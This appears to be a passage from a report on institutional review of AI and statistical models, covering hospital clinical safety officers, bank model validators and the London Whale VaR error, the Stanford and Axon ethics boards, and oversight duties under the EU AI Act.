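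Authority does little to help the person checking each output. The doctors in these experiments were free to reject the advice but often did not realise that they should. Authority matters much more for the safety officer, who may have to tell a hospital's managers that they cannot use a product they have already paid for. It also matters after launch, when someone may need to switch a system off. At Adesuyi and colleagues' hospital, arrangements for monitoring the fracture software and deciding when to stop it were 40% complete when staff began using it, and those for a second system, which helps to read prostate scans, were 20% complete. The hospital had completed all the data protection requirements for both. The trust's own team made these assessments afterwards, so the percentages are approximate, but the team had no obvious reason to understate its preparations.

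Changing the order of work may be more effective than telling doctors to pay attention. The American regulator approved Paige's cancer detector only as a second reader, so the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. British approval also allows pathologists to consult the software while they are still deciding, and the three NHS trusts used it that way. The American arrangement is slower, and it does not remove automation bias, since the pathologists in the 2025 experiment showed that bias even though they gave their own estimates first. But it produces two separate opinions, and a hospital can send the cases where they disagree to a second pathologist.

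Specialists may also get worse at checking AI as they rely on it more. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. If the software was the cause, a safety case that relies on doctors' skill would need regular review, even if the software never changed.

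### How far clinical knowledge goes

Clinicians are good judges of whether a system is safe to deploy when the main uncertainty is how it will affect patients. They knew that Paige could miss cancer on one slide without missing the patient's cancer, and that a sepsis alert is of little use once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. A developer is unlikely to learn this from its own test data.

Clinicians are less well placed to judge how a model will behave with unfamiliar data, or whether an update has changed its behaviour. A safety officer who is a nurse or a surgeon needs an engineer's help with these questions, and the engineer who knows most about the product usually works for the manufacturer. The officer is also employed by the hospital, and the NHS expects hospitals to increase productivity by 2% a year. Professional registration gives the officer a reason to resist pressure to approve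 a product, but not the time to investigate it properly.

The researchers who surveyed compliance propose combining central assessment with local risk management, and giving safety officers a proper career structure. They also want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, to enforce the standards. A central team with engineers and statisticians could test each product once, instead of leaving more than a hundred trusts to repeat the work or skip it. Local officers could then concentrate on hazards from the hospital's own systems, such as the one created when it removed patients' names from Paige's slides. Hospitals might treat central approval as sufficient and stop looking for these hazards, so the inspectors would need to check that each hospital had done its own part.

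## Independent model reviewers inside banks

Most clinical safety officers fit software reviews around other duties, but large banks employ full-time model validators, whose job is the closest existing one to that of an AI risk reviewer. They check the statistical models that colleagues build to price investments, approve loans or detect fraud. The bank pays them, but they belong neither to the team that built the model nor to the one that wants to use it, which puts them in the second line of the three lines model.

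### Effective challenge

Banks had model validators before 2011, but that April US regulators made them standard at large banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined in its covering letter as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

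According to the letter, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they work apart from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving models. They need to understand the mathematics well enough to find its weak points. They also need the authority and the backing of senior managers to make developers act on their findings.

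Reviewers who lack skill, independence or authority can fail even if they have the others. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had the skill and no stake in the product, but could not make other hospitals switch it off. Boeing's delegated engineers knew enough to question MCAS, but Boeing set their pay and could ignore their doubts.

SR 11-7 was formally only advice. But according to an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, examiners expected banks to follow it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was in effect a rule.

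### How a validation works

Suppose a bank's analysts build a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. They give the validators a file describing the model's purpose, data and assumptions, why they chose the method, and their test results. The tests should cover borrowers who were not in the training data, preferably including some from a later period.

The validators first ask whether the model's design makes sense. If it was trained only on firms that received loans, its estimates for the kind of firm the bank used to reject are little better than guesses. A model trained on data from years of low interest rates may also perform poorly when rates are high. Loan officers can help at this stage because they know how struggling firms behave. The validators also check that the software matches its documentation, often by rebuilding part of it, and compare the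 model's results with those of a simpler model.

The validators then compare predictions with outcomes. If the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 100 should default. Suppose 160 do. If defaults were independent of one another, the total would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, so bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation. But a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validators have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual.

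Banks use different labels for their verdicts, but validators can generally approve a model, approve it with conditions or reject it. A condition might cap the size of loans the model can approve, or set a deadline for fixing a fault. Under SR 11-7, a bank was not supposed to use a model with significant deficiencies until it had fixed them, except under very tight constraints.

A business head who disagrees with the validators' verdict can usually appeal to a risk committee or the chief risk officer, who may grant an exception. Executives can therefore overrule validators, much as OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety staff. But a well-run bank records its exceptions, and government examiners can ask to see them. Internal auditors check that the process works but generally do not repeat the validators' tests.

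### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012 one of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, held such large positions in credit derivatives that other traders called him the London Whale. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio. A task force of JPMorgan executives reported on the losses in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own report that March.

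JPMorgan limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. Meanwhile, the office was seeking approval for a new VaR model. When it began using the model at the end of January, its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, with no matching cut in its positions.

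The man who built the new VaR model had never built one before, and the bank did not give him the support he requested. He reported to a senior trader who thought the old model exaggerated the risk. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand.

One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result was 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or 4.8%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

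### What JPMorgan's reviewers saw

The office needed approval from the Model Review Group, a separate part of the bank. The reviewers saw the spreadsheets and described the process as "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They told the office to automate the calculations but approved the model without waiting and did not follow up. The office never finished the automation.

The reviewers also tested the model too briefly. They compared its estimates with the portfolio's actual gains and losses on some trading days in a two-month period. The modeller told them the office lacked the data for a longer test, and they accepted this.

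A simplified calculation shows how little such a test can prove. Suppose the reviewers had 20 days of results and daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution. If the model were correct, losses should exceed VaR on about one day. If it reported half the true risk, they should exceed VaR on about four days, but there is a 19% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would look acceptable. Over 250 days the expected numbers are about 12 and 51, so the two models would be easy to tell apart. Even a longer test might have missed the spreadsheet error, because the task force could not establish when the error entered the calculation.

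The investment office wanted a quick decision because it was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up under this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. The modeller, his manager and the office's own risk staff all thought the old model was too cautious, so they took a sudden halving of the reported risk as a correction when they should have asked more questions.

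SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The reviewers were formally independent of the traders and competent enough to spot the spreadsheet problem, but they did not require the office to fix it before approval. It is hard to know whether they lacked the authority to do so or chose not to use it.

A stricter review of the new model might not have prevented the losses. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and its managers generally ignored the breaches or had the limits raised. By another measure, the office could have lost $6.3 billion over a year, close to what the bank eventually lost, but its chief market risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage". Still, the new model kept the office under an important limit while its traders roughly tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

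Outside supervisors missed the warning too. JPMorgan told the OCC in January that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, and Senate investigators found that the OCC did not ask why.

Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation". According to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*, he said JPMorgan had since strengthened its model review group and reviewed all its market VaR models. The task force itself had a problem with independence. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that its conclusions about Dimon's responsibility matched those he had already reached himself. Still, much of what outsiders know about the reviewers' mistakes comes from the task force's report, which was frank about staff below the chief executive.

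### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to 15 years of experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The law firm Davis Polk writes that many had considered the old guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The Consumer Bankers Association was among the groups that wanted a lighter approach. In a letter to the White House science office, CBA (2025) asked for rules that were "risk-based and innovation-centric", and for better training to relieve bank regulators of "ungrounded concerns" about AI.

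The regulators kept effective challenge but changed their description of what reviewers need for it, which is now expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. They also wrote that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". They have a point, since JPMorgan's reviewers were in a separate group and still approved a faulty model. But a bank could use the sentence to justify putting validators closer to the people whose work they check.

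Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that makes an exception should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. JPMorgan's investment office would presumably have cited an urgent need in January 2012.

The new definition of a model also excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's VaR model would still count, because it applied statistical theory. But SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets were prone to error, and the London Whale case showed that an arithmetic mistake can make a model wrong even when it is based on sophisticated theory.

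The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with complex models. The largest change is that regulators promise, in both the guidance and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), that failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

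That promise may weaken validators even at banks that keep them. Under SR 11-7, a validator could tell a trading manager that examiners would object to an untested model. Now the validator has to persuade the manager, or the manager's superiors, that the model could lose the bank money. That is often true, so banks have good reasons to keep validating models. But the argument is hardest to win when a risky business is making large profits.

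### Generative AI and examiners

The 2026 guidance covers traditional statistical models and most older forms of AI, but not generative AI, which produces text or other content, or AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to cover. They expect banks to use their existing risk practices to decide what controls these systems need. In April, the regulators said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

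A loan model produces a number that validators can compare with what borrowers later do. A language model that reads a loan application and writes a recommendation is harder to check. It may word its advice differently each time, and the wording as well as the conclusion may sway a loan officer. Validators would have to test the officer and the software together, as researchers have done with doctors.

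*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the exclusion does not free banks from managing these risks. It says regulators designed SR 11-7 to combat the danger of using bad models, and in its successor they also recognise the danger of not using models at all. Both dangers are real, but customers may be the ones harmed when a bank relies on untested software.

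By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners whose title comes from an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Riskier uses may call for "more independent validation". This framework is also not compulsory, and Morrison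 Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no new expectations for banks.

Other limits on examiners could matter. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that these policies could prevent them from keeping up with AI risks.

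### Models bought from outside

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors often keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to understand how a purchased model works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The bank's own staff or an outside firm can validate the model. After that, the bank should keep comparing the model's output with real results and evaluate any changes it makes to the model to suit its business.

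Validators who cannot inspect a model can still test it on the bank's past customers. A bank that bought the small-business loan model could run it on 5,000 old applications, count the defaults it failed to predict and compare the model's performance with that of the bank's existing method. This would reveal poor performance on the kinds of borrower the bank has already served, but it might not show how the model would treat other kinds.

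The vendor of a general-purpose AI model may update it often, so a bank might validate one version and end up using another. A large bank can demand notice of updates, or the right to stay on an old version while it tests the new one. A small bank has less bargaining power and fewer validators, so it would make sense for it to share the cost of testing with other banks that use the same product.

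### A profession without a licence

Few American software engineers sought a licence, because few employers required one. Banks, however, had to hire model validators even though nobody licensed them. Regulators told banks to have people with certain skills check their models, and examiners looked for evidence that the banks had done so.

Model validation has some features of a profession, since validators share methods and a vocabulary and can move between banks. Candidates for the Financial Risk Manager qualification, a private credential, study the 2011 guidance, as AnalystPrep's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* shows. But validators don't need that qualification, and no professional body can stop a careless validator from working. A validator who approves a dangerous model may lose their job but, unlike a clinical safety officer, has no registration to lose. The banks'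 example suggests that a government could create a large body of paid AI reviewers by requiring reviews, without first agreeing on an exam, but that the reviewers' position would depend on the requirement staying in force.

### Whether in-house independence is enough

Validators have better access than almost any outsider because they can read the code, question the developers and return when the model changes. Examiners can also check the validators' reports, which matters because no regulator has the staff to test every model at every bank.

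Validators work for the same bank as the people whose models they judge, and the London Whale case suggests that a separate reporting line does not protect them enough when a powerful business unit wants an answer quickly. A bank could make approval expire automatically if the developer misses a deadline for fixing the model. With that rule, JPMorgan's reviewers would not have had to confront the investment office again over its spreadsheets. Examiners could also ask about any new model that sharply lowers reported risk.

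Even a fully independent validator would protect the bank first. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank is usually harmed when its models are wrong about money, but it may be harmed much less when a profitable loan model rejects thousands of people who would have repaid. Fair-lending laws prohibit some of these refusals, and compliance staff check for them, but nobody represents applicants in the validation itself. An AI developer that copied the banks' system would have a wider version of this gap, because many of the people its models could harm are not its customers.

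## Ethics review boards at Stanford and Axon

An ethics board is supposed to look out for people whom nobody represents, such as loan applicants when a bank validates its models. Its members usually come from philosophy, law, social science and advocacy as well as computing, and they ask whom a project could hurt even if it works as planned.

Most proposals for such boards start from the medical research ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board. The American system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers need the committee's approval before they collect data from people, and again if they change the design. Committees rarely reject a study outright. They usually return it with comments, which researchers must address before they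 can start.

Researchers often complain about these committees. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, write that ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise for some. Another complaint is delay. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* recommends building on the more flexible approaches committees developed during the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests that ordinary review had been slower than necessary. Inconsistency is harder to assess. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, watched committees discuss 17 applications and noted that few people had looked closely at how members reach their decisions. Without such research, nobody can say how often two committees would disagree about the same study.

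For AI, the larger problem is the narrow scope of these committees' reviews. Under US rules, they "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. A committee would therefore check how a team treats the volunteers who test its face recognition software, but not what a police state might do with the finished product. If the team used only public photographs, the committee might decline to review the project at all.

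### How Stanford reviews harms to society

Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford University, pointed out this gap in an email about a rejected grant application. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the application, recalls in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he developed a new kind of review from her remark. This Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 and covers grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

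Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain the procedure in *ESR*. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to vulnerable groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applies them. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

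HAI first selects the proposals it wants to fund, based on their merits, and sends only those to the ethics panel. The panel's members teach subjects ranging from computer science and medicine to history and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a contrasting field. They write comments for the applicants and privately rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply. HAI releases no money until this process is complete. The panel can therefore delay a grant and recommend refusing it, but HAI makes the final decision.

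In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project.

One of the large grants was for AI tutors. The panel noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might learn to focus on those who were easiest to keep. Students likely to drop out, who are disproportionately poor, would then get less help. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. In reply, the team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity.

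The panel was easier to satisfy in the case of a noninvasive system for measuring stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. When the panel asked for specific protections, the researchers explained how they would secure the data but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised to explain the privacy features in all their papers, and the panel recommended the grant. That promise might influence other researchers, but it would not restrain an employer who bought the system.

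### What the Stanford researchers said

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though some whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if required. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have also asked for reviews of projects outside the grant scheme, which suggests that they found the process useful.

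Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of them was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to affect work that had barely begun. Five reported no change, and another had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

These results come from the people who designed the review, although outside colleagues conducted the interviews. Nobody measured what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few had applied for these grants because of the ethics process. The survey also cannot show whether any project did less harm, because that would require following the technology for years after it left the university.

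By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation. The submission gives no count of refusals. Bias was the most common risk, arising in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%.

One team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the software to design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel. The panel then began developing its own framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. A medical committee would have had no reason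 to raise the problem, because the work involved no patients.

Stanford's panel reviews research long before deployment, when the design is still easy to change. It does not review the work again if a company later turns it into a product, and a company has more money at stake than a professor applying for a grant.

### The vote on Taser drones

Axon, based in Arizona, makes body cameras and the Taser, a weapon that incapacitates people with an electric shock. In 2018 it set up the Axon AI Ethics Board, an outside group that initially had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy. The board could only advise, but Axon often took its advice. In 2019 the company agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras. It also disconnected a feature for collecting evidence from social media after the board objected, according to the Policing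 Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to make a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. Nine former board members describe what followed in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report with the Policing Project at New York University's law school. The board studied the idea for over a year and decided to consider only the use it found most persuasive, as an alternative to shooting an armed person. A Taser's maximum range is 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could get close without putting an officer in danger.

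The board designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could think of. A person would have to decide on every shot, and the drone's weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was allowed. Independent auditors would test any software that helped aim it. All but one member also wanted to require elected legislators to authorise the drone before a police force could use it.

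The board also asked whether Tasers reduce violence. At its request, Axon paid for a review of the research, which found mixed results. In Chicago, police use of force rose by 10% overall after officers received Tasers, and they did not use guns less, though use of force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some carried Tasers, but the officers who had them may have been more aggressive to begin with.

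In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority agreed that the drone might save lives but did not trust police forces to follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police forces, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. In Florida, just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working in an average year. The majority also feared that rivals would copy the product and leave out the safeguards.

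### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the ethics board, to say that the company would develop the drones anyway and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to wait.

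Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced the plan on 2 June. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality," he wrote (quoted in Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The board's opposition appeared about 1,200 words into the press release.

The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and its members quickly saw practical problems. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working. Drones cannot open doors, and Axon later suggested cutting openings in all of them. The plan also relied on cameras throughout the school, though the board had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

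Nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had accepted Axon's past rejections of their advice, but that this time the company had broken its commitment to consult them. Axon then paused the project, and Smith said the debate had given the company "a deeper appreciation" of the issues, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

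Smith had also explained why he would not give the board power over the company. He said he had chosen members who were sceptical of the police because Axon already heard plenty from its police customers. A board with governing power, he argued, would need more members sympathetic to the police, which would defeat its purpose. He noted that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. His argument is a reasonable objection to giving a panel of critics a veto, but it does not explain why Axon gave the board two days' notice of a plan it had never examined.

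### What Axon did next

That September, Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that an Axon executive vice president leads it. The council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The Markup also found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

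In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for military and police use. Axon had not shipped any armed drones by then, but it was still exploring the idea and would not say whether the new council was advising on it.

Axon has since reopened the earlier decision on face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon cameras that searched for some 7,000 people on watch lists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Officers did not see the matches, which colleagues analysed later at the station. Smith (2025) writes in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready. The old board had objected largely because the software was unreliable, so a large improvement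 would be a good reason to reconsider. But Friedman said that Axon should publish its evidence of improvement and that legislators, not a vendor and a police force, should decide. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's risk assessment on the day they announced the trial.

### Whether ethical training adds anything

Stanford provides the best evidence that ethics reviewers notice things researchers miss. Its panel raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 it approved without asking for a reply. The researchers had written most often about whether their data represented everyone, while the panel was more likely to ask about harm to particular groups.

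But each pair of reviewers included someone from the project's own field, so it is impossible to tell how much the ethicists contributed. Two more engineers might also have found something new. Part of the benefit came before the review, because researchers had to think in order to write the statement. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". A fairer test would be to send the same proposals to a panel of engineers and a panel of ethicists, then compare what they found.

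The panel was also better at finding problems than at solving them. It suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six of the 35 projects. A medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms, though most people would probably expect an ethicist to do that.

At Axon, the majority's main arguments were about how police forces behave, and several of its members were lawyers or campaigners who had studied the police for years. An engineer asked to make the drone safer would have worked on its aim and its locks. The majority saw that this would not help if nobody disciplined an officer who misused it. That insight depends more on knowing the institutions that will use a product, and listening to people who have reason to fear them, than on moral philosophy.

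The board's experts did not agree. All twelve members saw the same evidence and assumed the same safeguards, but four reached the opposite conclusion from the other eight because they disagreed about how much risk of abuse to accept for a chance of fewer deaths. Almost all twelve wanted legislators to have a say, so they evidently did not think their own approval would be enough.

### Whether advice can work without a veto

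Sceptics of ethics boards say that advice changes little if the advisers lack technical knowledge or the power to refuse. Reviewers do need some technical knowledge. The question about AI tutors, for example, depended on understanding how a program learns from rewards. But reviewers can apparently fill some gaps by talking to the researchers. The Stanford panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The team explained that living near an ice sheet did not affect a community's sea level more than others', and the panel accepted the correction.

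The problem at Axon was that the company did not have to wait for its board's advice, not that the board lacked knowledge. The board had worked on the drone for a year, and its members included a professor of electrical and computer engineering and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, who later led the proposal for outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI's leaders, similarly, do not have to accept a recommendation from their own safety group.

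Even so, advice without a veto can make a difference. Axon dropped face recognition for six years, and embarrassment over the resignations helped stop the drone project for a time. But members can resign only once, and the company could then choose a more convenient council. Axon had agreed to a public report on the board's decision about the drone, but confidentiality agreements barred members from revealing product details the company had not made public.

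Stanford's panel, by contrast, can withhold a researcher's funding, at least until the review process ends. In the first year, it got replies without refusing anyone. Its power over funding probably explains why busy researchers answered every question, though professors who value their reputation at the university may also be easier to persuade than a company with a product to sell.

### Proposals for boards that can refuse

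Several writers want to give AI ethics boards the power that Axon's lacked. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, begin with Google's outside AI council, which the company dissolved in 2019 after eight days. Its members were to meet four times a year without pay, and nobody had settled which projects they would examine or who would act on their advice. Candelon et al. propose a board of insiders and outsiders that could veto any AI project and publish its recommendations and whether the company followed them.

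Publication would make it harder to bury an objection 1,200 words into a press release. But Candelon and colleagues say the company's chief risk officer should ideally chair the board, and they tell chief executives to make sure the board does not impede innovation. An executive who owes their job to the chief executive would find it hard to veto a product the chief executive wants.

Drukarch and Viktorova follow the medical model more closely in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*. Their committee would be separate from the project's leaders and would include engineers, ethicists, lawyers and advocates for the people affected. Its decisions would bind the project, and the company would link them to budgets and deadlines. The committee would first review a project while it was still an idea, and again if its scope changed. Under that rule, Axon would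 have needed a new review before moving its drone from police standoffs to schools.

Stanford HAI has suggested that the National Science Foundation ask all applicants how their work could harm society, as well as how it could help, which they already have to describe. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme did something similar on a large scale. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and outside experts then screened many of the proposals in line for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Such schemes don't cover companies that fund their own work.

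A company that gives its ethics board a veto can also revoke it or replace the members who use it. American medical committees are harder to sideline because federal regulations back their authority. Bernstein and colleagues see a drawback in detailed rules, which can encourage compliance for show, and they value their freedom to change the Stanford process as they learn. That freedom suits a university that wants its review to succeed, but some companies might prefer a weaker review. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

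## The EU AI Act's division of the work

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, makes some checks compulsory, unlike the ethics boards that universities and companies set up and can weaken or abolish. It gives part of the work to each of the three groups. Developers' own staff assess most kinds of high-risk system before sale. Independent certifiers assess the others, mainly those in products that already needed certifying, such as medical devices. Hospitals, employers and other deployers must then appoint people to oversee the system, and these will often be specialists in the field. None of these duties applies before December 2027, because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

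### Who assesses a system before sale

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements for selling it. For high-risk AI, those requirements include risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A system can count as high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes biometrics, education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. It can also qualify as part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws.

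Under *Article 43*, developers assess their own systems for every high-risk purpose the Act lists except biometrics, and no outsider has to approve the result. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires them to confirm that their quality management meets the Act's standards, compare the system's technical documents with the legal requirements, and verify that they developed the system as the documents describe.

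Most AI medical devices go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the developer's technical documents and its quality management, which it keeps checking afterwards. It can also ask for the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model.

The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, just as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes an exception for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office assigns the work to a notified body, though the company still pays. The exception will cover few systems because it leaves out medical devices and other regulated products, but it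 would be a good approach for the rest.

If developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, fully apply official technical standards, they can assess the system themselves or hire a notified body. They must use a notified body if the standards do not exist yet or they have followed only part of them. Once the standards are complete, a company selling face recognition may therefore be able to approve its own product.

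*Recital 125*, part of the Act's preamble, limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety and the risks of other AI systems are different in nature. A body that has spent years testing heart monitors is a sensible choice to assess one that contains AI, but it may know little about whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed purposes, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

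This arrangement is practical, but it exempts software that could deprive someone of a job or a benefit from the outside examination usually required for software that could injure someone. The benefits model that wrongly flagged 495 honest claimants would need only its developer's approval before sale.

### What deployers must do

The Act makes developers and deployers share responsibility for human oversight. Under *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject its advice and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Governments that consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police and border authorities.

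Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the regulator.

The Act does not specify how much training is enough. The 2026 amendments also weakened a separate duty to make staff literate in AI. Organisations must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems, and meeting the looser literacy rule does not satisfy that duty.

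Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what specific harm it could cause them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then send the results to a regulator, but they do not have to wait for its approval.

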